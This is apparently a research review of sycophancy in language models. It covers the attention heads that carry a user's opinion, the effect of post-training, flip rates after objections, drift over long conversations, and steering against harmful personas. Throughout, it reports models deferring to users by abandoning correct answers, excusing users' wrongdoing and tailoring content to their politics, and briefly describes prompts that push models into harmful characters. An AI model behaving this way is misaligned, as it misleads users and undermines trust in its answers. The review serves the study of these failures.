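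Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers and writers. From the position where the answer begins, a reader's strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the cued option. A writer mostly attends elsewhere, but patching it restores many answers. There is only weak evidence for the relay these names suggest, in which readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers. In Llama, the three main readers are in layers 16, 18 and 20, and the three main writers are in layers 15, 15 and 17. Information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so the readers in layers 18 and 20 can't feed any of these writers. Gupta and colleagues tested the relay only in Gemma-2-2b, where random heads from the same layers also acted through the writers. They also point out that a head may attend to a letter simply because the model is about to choose it.

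The writers' locations fit well with the findings of Chen and colleagues. Llama's most important writer is in layer 17, where the answer first becomes visible. The other two are in layer 15, after the opinion arrives and before the model retrieves the answer.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates the questions on which a model follows a cue from those on which it resists. It found such a direction for each type of cue in five chat models, but the directions often differed between cues. In Llama, the direction for fake earlier answers even pointed partly away from the one for a user's guess. This is compatible with the cues sharing heads, because one head can write different vectors for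 different cues. Steering against the directions restored 7% to 20% of the changed answers, far fewer than patching eight heads did.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports a similar pattern for social pressure. The researchers used system prompts to make Gemma-2-9B-it agree out of warmth, to flatter, or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. The resulting texts were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8% of the time. A classifier that saw the activations was always right from layer 14 onward, but the three system prompts differed, so the activations could reflect the instructions alone. When the researchers removed those prompts and relied on the situation to create the pressure, accuracy was still 96.7%. However, different kinds of situation use different words, so this result could reflect the wording.

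The paper's abstract describes distinct attention circuitry, but its tests of single heads mostly found shared heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for agreement meant to flatter or to avoid conflict, and none was specific to either of those two. Even the most important heads for warmth accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect. As with the quiz cues, the three kinds of agreement differ more clearly in what the network represents than in which heads they depend on.

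### What each stage of training changes

In Llama-3.1-8B, post-training roughly doubled the influence of heads that already carried the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training and found seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in both versions. The chat model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 on the normalized scale, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The answer retrieval heads barely changed.

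The July study of directions seems to contradict this. Gupta and colleagues found only 11 cases in which the Llama base model switched from a correct answer to the cued one, against about 5,950 for the chat model, and concluded that post-training largely shapes the tendency. But they gave both models identical prompts. A base model that can't handle the chat format gets few questions right to begin with, so it has few correct answers to give up.

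In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing both versions on plain text, which both can handle. The table shows harmful cue following on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, chat model | Chat format, base | Chat format, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
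| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, post-training appears to create the tendency to follow a user's opinion in Llama and Gemma. In plain text, the same training reduces it, except in OLMo-2, where it increases. That increase was not significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

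A base model starts to follow cues in chat format after surprisingly little fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. They tested it on a fixed set of questions that another version of Llama had got wrong because of a cue. The model chose the cued option about a fifth of the time before fine-tuning and 86% to 94% of the time afterward, at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code raised the rate to between 81% and 91%.

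Placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question had part of the same effect without any training. When the dialogue was written as turns between a user and an assistant, the base model followed the cue on 19 of 41 cued prompts (46%) in a matched comparison. It followed none of the cues when the same texts appeared without the speaker roles. The 41 prompts covered only 11 distinct questions, shown with up to four types of cue.

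Huang and Cai's study left open whether instruction data had taught OLMo-3 a compliant character or only how a dialogue works. At least in Llama, learning to answer in a dialogue seems to be enough to make the model agree with a user's mistake, since neither the code examples nor the ordinary ones rewarded such agreement.

Later training can strengthen the effect. Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 both end with a stage of reinforcement learning in which automatic checks, rather than human preferences, provide the reward. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the cued option before and after this stage. The effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was the 70B version of Tülu-3, whose weights hardly changed in the final stage. For mild cues, the effect grew by 7.5 percentage points in the 8B version of Tülu-3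 and by 7.4 in the 7B version of OLMo-2. Human judges who like agreement can't have directly caused these increases, because the reward at this stage didn't come from people.

To locate the change, they ran the checkpoint from before this stage with the attention patterns from the checkpoint after it, and vice versa. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of a user's guess 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tülu-3, which shares its base model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were layers 10 to 15, around the depth where Chen and colleagues saw the opinion arrive. An early control failed because some random sets of layers in Tülu-3 worked just as well, but those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. They then tested 20 new random sets per model, excluding the circuit's layers, and every set moved the effect by less than 30%.

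The increase isn't inevitable. Meta's own chat model starts from the same base model as Tülu-3 8B, but a cue raised the probability of the cued option by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model than in the finished Tülu-3.

### How much the circuit explains

These experiments need access to a model's activations, so they cover open models, mostly small ones. Chen and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The largest model in which Gupta and colleagues traced the circuit, Qwen-2.5-14B, has 14 billion. Its circuit was much more diffuse than those in the smaller models. The best eight heads restored 44% of the changed answers, and the best sixteen restored 58%. Nobody has shown whether frontier models, which are far larger, have a compact circuit of this kind.

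Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions. When Gupta and colleagues patched the heads they had identified on open trivia questions, they restored 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, where random heads restored up to 5.4%. This seems to conflict with the finding of Chen and colleagues that eight of ten opinion heads are the same for free-form questions. But the two groups patched different heads, and Chen and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the first token of the answer, so the same heads can rank highest while explaining less of the whole reply.

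Gupta and colleagues tested whether models give in because they are unsure, rather than because of a cue-following circuit. Low confidence on the prompt without the cue predicted harmful cue following to some extent. But raising or lowering a model's confidence by steering its activations had no consistent effect on how often it followed the cue.

The user's reliability also seems to have little effect on the circuit. When the user began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option, Gemma-2-2b chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without any cue. Gupta and colleagues also tested ordinary guesses, multiplying the model's attention to the guess by 0.1. This removed 75% of the harmful cue following that the guess had added, but it also removed 76% of the accuracy added by correct guesses. In a smaller test with Llama, the same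 change removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit.

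## How often does one hint or objection change a model's answer?

Researchers usually measure this with one of two experiments. In the hint experiment, they compare a model's answers to the clean and cued prompts. In the pushback experiment, the model answers, the user objects, and the model answers again. Both produce a flip rate:

flip rate = answers that changed ÷ questions asked

Hint experiments often count only changes toward the suggested option. A bare objection such as "Are you sure?" includes no suggested option, so experiments that use one count every change of answer.

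Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, put invented user biographies before questions of opinion, and larger models more often gave the answer the user would favour. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints that changed models' answers, though the models' explanations rarely mentioned the hints. Sharma and colleagues (2023) challenged assistants' correct answers, and the assistants often abandoned them. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models and found the same tendency in all ten.

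Hints still change many answers. Gupta and colleagues found this in small open models, and Shapira and colleagues found it in Claude Sonnet 5. Hints changed Claude Opus 5's answers much less often.

### Objections in a simulated agent loop

People or software may ask an AI agent to reconsider as it works through a multi-step task. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether such requests make sycophancy worse. Six models labeled 200 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented, as "truthful" or "deceptive".

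Each model did this under four conditions. In the first, it simply answered. In the second, the user replied "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." In the third, the user said the model was wrong and asserted the opposite verdict. In the fourth, the model listed three reasons for its judgment and three against before answering again. The table gives results for the second and third conditions as shares of all 200 reviews.

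| Model | Changed after "Are you sure?" | Changed after the opposite claim | Gave up a correct answer after the opposite claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 11.0% | 34.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.5% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| o3 | 8.5% | 24.5% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.5% | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0% | 21.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 15.5% | 13.0% |

A specific counter-claim therefore changed about three times as many answers as a bare question. But the published figures are inconsistent. If o3 gave up correct answers on 18.0% of the reviews and fixed wrong ones on the other 6.5%, its accuracy should have fallen by 11.5 percentage points, but the reported fall is 7.0. DeepSeek V3's accuracy should have fallen by 21 points, but the reported fall is also 7.0. All six models show a gap of this kind, so the rates in the table are only a rough guide.

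The study's main measure of "amplification" is the rise in the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. Jittham gives the average rise as 12.8 points, although the results for the six models average 11.2. This rise can't measure agreement with the user, because the user argued for "deceptive" whenever the model had said "truthful". GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful at first. If it had switched to the user's answer every time, that share would have dropped to 7.5%, but it rose to 96.5%.

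The agentic setting adds a good reason to worry, because requests to reconsider are routine in an agent's work and a wrong change at one step can spoil later steps. But Jittham's models had no tools and weren't working through a longer task, and each conversation in the pushback conditions contained only one objection, so the study can't establish Jittham's claim that the effect compounds. The models are also older, and the task is so difficult that V3 was right only 51.5% of the time before anyone objected.

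### Why the same flip rate can mean different things

Suppose three models each answer 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and each changes 20 answers after an objection. All three have a flip rate of 20%.

| Model | Answers it would change without an objection | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady | 20 | 14 | 6 | 62% |
| Servile | 0 | 14 | 6 | 62% |
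| Well-judging | 0 | 2 | 18 | 86% |

The unsteady model changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's objection. The servile model changes its answer when the user objects, whether or not the answer was right, so it abandons correct and wrong answers in proportion to how many it has of each. The well-judging model uses the objection to find its mistakes.

The reported results for o3 look like those of the servile model. The user in Jittham's third condition always contradicted the model, so a perfect judge with o3's initial accuracy of 73.5% would have changed its answer on the 26.5% of reviews it got wrong. That is close to the 24.5% that o3 changed. But o3 went from right to wrong on 18.0% of the reviews and from wrong to right on 6.5%, which is what we would expect if it had picked the answers to change at random.

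A low flip rate can also mislead. Laban and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell after a challenge, and they point out that a "stubborn" model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

### Random change and uncertainty

Chat models normally choose each token at random, according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers "acceptable" 80% of the time and "wrong" 20% of the time, two independent answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In a conversation, the second answer isn't independent, because the first is in the model's context and the model tends to repeat it. Even so, some of the changes that follow an objection would have happened without it.

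Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, removed these changes with a matched control. They replayed the same conversation with the user's remark deleted and everything else identical, including the request to answer again. The effect of the remark is then:

effect = share changed with the remark − share changed without it

They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The control matters most for models that often change their answers without any objection. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection, and an ordinary flip rate would have counted those changes as effects of the user's objection. Jittham's study had no such control, although it used settings that remove most of the randomness.

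To measure uncertainty, Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times before applying any pressure. They counted a model as near its boundary on a question if at least 4 of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest. On average across ten models, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often near the boundary than on questions where all 21 answers agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect near the boundary was 91.7 percentage points, but this was based on only ten questions.

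A user's opinion sometimes changed even an answer that a model had given every time. In one question, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, and again in a control that repeated the question without a comment. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it answered "wrong". Across all the questions that Sonnet 5 had answered the same way every time, the opinion changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often than the control did. The models were this consistent on most of the 240 questions, so these small effects still made up about half of the total effect for the three models that opinions moved most.

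A model's first answer can also differ by chance from its usual one. When the conversation contained the answer that a model gives less often, nine of ten models were far more likely to abandon it, almost regardless of what the user said. A flip rate would count this change as giving in, even though the model is returning to its usual answer.

### How much an objection is worth as evidence

Changing an uncertain answer after an objection can be sensible if people object more often when the model is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) estimated how often real users push back, using a language model to judge whether the assistant's position was correct. When the assistant had disagreed with the user, users pushed back 19.3% of the time if it was correct and 23.8% if it was incorrect. When it had endorsed the user's position, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%.

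By Bayes' rule, pushback multiplies the odds that the assistant is wrong by 23.8 ÷ 19.3, or about 1.2, in the first case and by about 1.7 in the second. When a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged who was right in 150 disagreements, the factor was about 1.9. With a factor of 1.9, a model that was 90% sure should lower its confidence to about 82% and keep its answer. A model that was 55% sure of one answer out of two should lower its confidence to about 39% and switch. The result is exploratory and depends on a model's opinion of who was right, but it suggests that an ordinary objection is weak evidence and should change an answer only in close cases.

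In most experiments an objection is even weaker evidence of an error, because the script delivers it after every answer, right or wrong, and the model cannot detect this. In this study, by contrast, the language model that simulated the user objected more than twice as often when the assistant was incorrect as when it was correct. A chat model tuned on such conversations could learn to give objections more weight than those from real users deserve.

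### Scoring the direction of a change

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count separately how often a model corrects a wrong answer and how often it gives up a right one. Huang and Zhang did this with arithmetic problems in which a model had to track two counters through many rounds of a short program and say whether one of them passed a threshold. Two Claude models responded to pressure in opposite ways.

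Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly worked through the problem again after an objection. When the researchers asked again without objecting, 15% of its replies showed numerical working. Under four of the six civil remarks tested, 70% to 91% of replies showed working, and at least 84% of those reached the correct answer. A mild objection made the model give up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than correct ones.

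An opposing opinion made Claude Haiku 4.5 change its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often. When it replied without written working, it switched to the user's side 98% of the time. It abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Both models would seem easily swayed if judged only by how often they changed their answers, but only Sonnet 4.6 was checking its answer.

Even a model that checks can rely too much on a derivation already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with a prepared one. A correct answer was much harder to overturn when it came with a full, correct derivation than when the result appeared alone. When the user objected, a derivation with an error in one round also made the model less likely to give up the resulting wrong answer. Still, the model abandoned faulty derivations far more often than sound ones, in 57%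 versus 6% of replies to one objection and 38% versus 4% to the other. On new problems, a correct derivation no longer clearly protected the answer.

Small models can look less selective than they are about which answers they change if they have no room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using one uninformative challenge. With short replies, the models that gave up more correct answers also fixed more wrong ones, and suppressing one behaviour suppressed the other. When the models had space to finish their reasoning, the two behaviours no longer moved together, and in most settings corrections became the larger effect. In short replies, telling one of the models, Qwen3-4B, not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference. It gave up correct answers 7.9% of the time without the instruction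 and 7.3% with it, and corrected wrong ones 13.4% of the time without it and 14.2% with it.

Other benchmarks now score both harmful and beneficial changes of answer. Huang and Zhang list several, including Sinha's *SycoBench-600* (2026), which measures "correction selectivity" in seven models, and a 2026 study by Qu and colleagues, which separates harmful from beneficial revisions in four open models. A reliable source or a sound argument tests responsiveness more strictly than a bare challenge, because it gives the model a reason to change its answer, so a refusal counts as a fault.

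### Opinions and objections give different rankings

Users can disagree by stating a contrary opinion or by disputing the answer without stating one. Huang and Zhang tested both on the moral questions, at several levels of confidence or force. The ten models they compared ranked similarly from one opinion to another (average correlation 0.82) and from one civil objection to another (0.88). But how much opinions swayed a model did not predict how much objections did (average correlation −0.01). The table shows how many percentage points each remark added to the rate of changed verdicts.

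| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | Mild objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

This result is surprising because each question allowed only two verdicts, so disputing one implied the other. It fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stating an answer and expressing doubt without giving one affect a model through partly different attention heads, though that study covered only small open models. Huang and Zhang caution that the two types of remark also differ in how confident they sound, so naming a verdict may not explain the result.

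The rankings also depend on the answer format. With yes/no questions instead of free-form answers, the correlation between the two types rose to 0.65. Part of that rise occurred because pressure made many models say "no" more often, however the question was phrased. On phrasings where this tendency couldn't inflate the result, the correlation was 0.34.

### What developers measure

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The table above supports this for mild objections, which moved Sonnet 5 by 4.0 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 15.2. But opposing opinions moved Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's assessment, because its page on protecting users' well-being defines sycophancy broadly as telling people what they want to hear,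 which covers flattery as well as changed answers. The system card also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or dismissive. Less flattery would be little improvement if it came from more general negativity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test much like the hint experiment, in which researchers add a patient's opinion to a health question and check whether it influences the model's answer. But the score measures how well a second model can detect that influence, mainly by reading Astra's reasoning, and not how often the answer changes. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, and it presumably had a detectable effect in at least a tenth of the cases behind the published scores, because OpenAI leaves out results where fewer than 10% of cases show one. The mental-health tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026)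 are even further from measuring how often answers change, since they score whether each reply follows OpenAI's policies.

These measurements can't be used to rank Claude against GPT models, or to compare a developer's claims with a flip rate measured by outside researchers. Huang and Zhang's study allows a better comparison because every model received the same remarks, but it includes Claude Opus 5, not Opus 5.5. Nine of its eleven models also ran without visible reasoning, which may not be how people use them.

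### Is mimicking the default?

If "default" means that a chat model will usually adopt the user's view unless something prevents it, the word fits Haiku 4.5 on arithmetic and Sonnet 5 on moral questions where its own answers were divided. It doesn't fit Opus 5, which kept its moral verdicts after an opposing opinion or mild objection, even near its boundary. It also doesn't fit most replies to "Are you sure?", since Jittham's six models kept at least 89% of their answers after that question.

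The same model can also behave differently on different tasks. On moral questions, a user's opinion changed GPT-5 mini's answers more easily than any other model's, but it barely affected GPT-5 mini's answers on arithmetic. A tendency to give the user's opinion too much weight could produce this difference if the model gives more weight to its own calculation than to its own moral judgment. A fixed habit of agreeing would not, because it would affect both tasks similarly.

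## What do long conversations do to a model's positions?

By its fiftieth message, a conversation may contain arguments, documents, personal details about the user and dozens of the model's own replies. Any of these can change the model's answer, and some give it a good reason to change, so mimicking is harder to recognise in a long conversation than after a single hint.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

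In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same question again to measure any change in its beliefs. By "belief" they mean only a model's statements and actions. For stated beliefs, the model chose between two opposing statements. For behaviour, it described or carried out an action, sometimes by calling software tools, and GPT-5 mini classified which position the action implied.

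They used four tasks:

- **Debate:** Two models from different developers started with opposing views on a moral dilemma or a possibly unsafe request, and each tried to convince the other.
- **Persuasion:** One model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or citing respected people.
- **Reading:** The model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of political writing.
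- **Research:** An agent searched the web for material on the same works and wrote a report.

The questions asked after reading or research covered 51 political issues, such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed, first for stated belief and then for behaviour.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
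| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The figures for debate and persuasion are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed. GPT-5 changed more than half of its answers to these contested questions, but that doesn't mean it would change half of its views in general. Newer models have also replaced the 2025 models tested (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the percentages may not apply to current products.

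Stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. But the behaviour measure is hard to interpret. In one scenario, a model working at a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant who had no documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with relaxed views on immigration might have made the same decision.

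None of the four tasks includes a condition where the model is simply asked the question again, so some of the changes may be random. After web research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its actions. That gap would make sense if its actions varied a lot between attempts.

### Which changes look like mimicking?

A model that changes its view after a debate isn't mimicking if the other side gave a good reason. The moral dilemmas were written to have several defensible answers, so a good argument could reasonably settle them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused many of the possibly unsafe requests and argued that they could be harmful. If GPT-5 then refused as well, it may have been responding to a real danger.

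Comparing the persuasion techniques gives better evidence. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to allow a loud street performance that lacks some of its permits. Facts about noise or crowd safety are much more relevant to that decision than a famous person's approval. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs when the persuader relied on facts and 64.4% when it relied on respected people. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 27.2% and 15.1%. GPT-5 was almost as easy to persuade with a weak kind of reason as with a strong one, which suggests that much of its change was deference to a persistent opponent. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the persuader was a language model that may have invented its facts, and it may have included sound arguments while citing respected people.

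After reading political texts, the models' stated beliefs moved toward the politics of the text. This might seem a clearer case of mimicking, because the texts included well-known books such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, which the models had probably seen in training, so summarising them should have added little evidence. But the movement was much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its stated beliefs after reading, with a net movement of only 4.5 percentage points toward the text's side, for both conservative and progressive texts. This implies that nearly four in ten of its changes went against the text, and neither persuasion nor mimicking explains those changes.

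Geng and colleagues also tested whether the changes depended on passages about the survey topics by hiding the sentences closest in meaning to each topic and asking the questions again. In this small test, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 76.7% of its answers after conservative texts and 63.3% after progressive ones, so those sentences had most of the effect on their own, even though they weren't necessary for it. A general argument for tradition or individual liberty can also support a view on gun control without mentioning guns, so a model that changes its answer when the relevant sentences are hidden isn't necessarily mimicking the text.

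Alternatively, the model may still be playing a role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of concepts such as factuality can change as a conversation develops. The changes are similar whether the model generates the conversation or only reads one written elsewhere. The paper suggests that this fits role-play better than a change in anything like belief. In the reading task, the prompt asked for a summary that captured "the spirit of the document", and a model may have answered the survey in the same spirit. That would be mimicking, because nobody asked it to stay in the role.

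### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by filling the context with material that contains no argument about the question. Temkit did this in *AMEL* (2026) and asked 12 models to judge whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Before the test item, the conversation contained 5 to 50 verdicts on other items, either 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, all newer than those in the study by Geng and colleagues.

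Temkit reports that the earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and by more on items where the model's verdict already varied. Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as 50. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a persona's influence kept growing along an S-shaped curve as they added examples. The two results are compatible only if earlier verdicts reach their full effect by the fifth one, or if they affect the model differently from persona examples.

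The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit concludes that models conform to their earlier verdicts, but its formula gives conformity a positive score, and the average score is −0.054. By that formula, models moved away from the prevailing verdict. Either the formula's sign or the conclusion must be wrong. A mixed history, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", also made "no" more likely, so part of the effect doesn't depend on which verdict came before.

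### Real users and memory profiles

The conversations so far were all artificial. To study real ones for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. Each student sent about 90 messages on average, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and tested the models for two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user. Perspective sycophancy, which an earlier version of the paper called "perspective mimesis", is excessive mirroring of the user's outlook, even when the model never says it agrees.

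To measure agreement, the researchers used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, with a student's real conversation, and with a memory profile (a short summary of what earlier chats revealed about the student). The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

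| Model | No context | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. This is surprising if the effect comes from what the model knows about the user, because the conversation contains everything in the profile and more. Jain and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arose because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the models may have treated approval as a form of personalisation. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile. If approval rose just as much, the instruction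 would be responsible.

The results for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, show that personalisation doesn't have to make a model more approving. But it still failed to mention the user's fault in 41% of cases when it was given no other information about the user.

In the perspective test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, once with the student's conversation and once without. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views on a four-point scale. Adding the conversation had no significant effect overall, but explanations scored about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model could accurately infer the student's politics than when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%.

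This kind of mirroring is harder to judge than approval of bad behaviour. The prompt asked for "one policy" on each subject, so there was no correct choice, and some users may want a policy they would support. But the students hadn't asked the model to tailor its choice to their politics. A student who wanted a neutral introduction to immigration policy couldn't tell that the model had chosen the example to suit them.

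### Is length itself the problem?

To separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content, Jain and colleagues also gave the models unrelated conversations from a public dataset, matched in length to the students' own. These raised agreement sycophancy by 15 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points with the students' real conversations, so length alone could account for most of that increase. Jain suggests in Zewe's article for MIT News, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that length may sometimes matter more than content.

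The Llama result needs particular caution because long contexts often made the model produce nonsense. The researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the real ones, so the remaining conversations may not be typical. A model close to producing nonsense might also approve of the user for reasons that have little to do with sycophancy.

Longer conversations don't generally seem to make factual answers worse. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models 999 yes/no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". The preceding turns contained either procedural remarks unrelated to the question, discussion of related subjects, vague discussion of invented things, or the same vague discussion with an attempt to steer the model toward the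 wrong answer.

Only Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as conversations grew longer, and only when it received the misleading material. Its odds of answering correctly rather than incorrectly fell by about 1.5% with each added turn, and it also answered "I don't know" less often. Phi-4-mini became more accurate with length under all four conditions, including the misleading one. The third model, DeepSeek-7B, was a poor test of resistance because it answered only 14% of the questions correctly when they appeared alone.

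The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Extra text doesn't have to change a model's answer to a factual question, but the decision to criticise a user depends more on tone and on what the model treats as its role. A long, friendly exchange might affect that decision without changing which facts the model can recall.

### Drift away from the Assistant

If post-training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, a long conversation could change a model's positions by moving the model toward a different character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this movement in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

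They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its activations while it answered a fixed set of questions. They also recorded its activations when it answered the same questions as the ordinary Assistant. The axis is the difference between the averages:

Assistant Axis = average Assistant activation − average role activation

A reply's position on this axis shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. A separate analysis of how the roles differ from one another found a similar direction to be the most important one, so the direction isn't just a product of this subtraction. It also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the Assistant and told it that it was a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Without the push, it said its name was Qwen.

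The researchers then had other models simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Typical triggers were messages in which the simulated user revealed emotional distress, demanded to know what the model experiences, or accused it of hiding behind its training.

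A model's position on the axis depends mainly on what the user has just said. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A gradual drift may therefore reflect a user whose messages become gradually more intense, rather than a model losing its way, as the word "drift" suggests. Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker of illegal financial information, then moved back toward the Assistant as the user asked practical questions. When the user next asked for something harmful, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

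Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the movement with a method called activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed, the method replaces h with:

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the current position on the axis. If τ is 10, the method moves a position of 6 by 4 units toward the Assistant and leaves a position of 12 unchanged. Without capping, prompts that told the models to play a harmful character succeeded at least 65% of the time. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut the rate of harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

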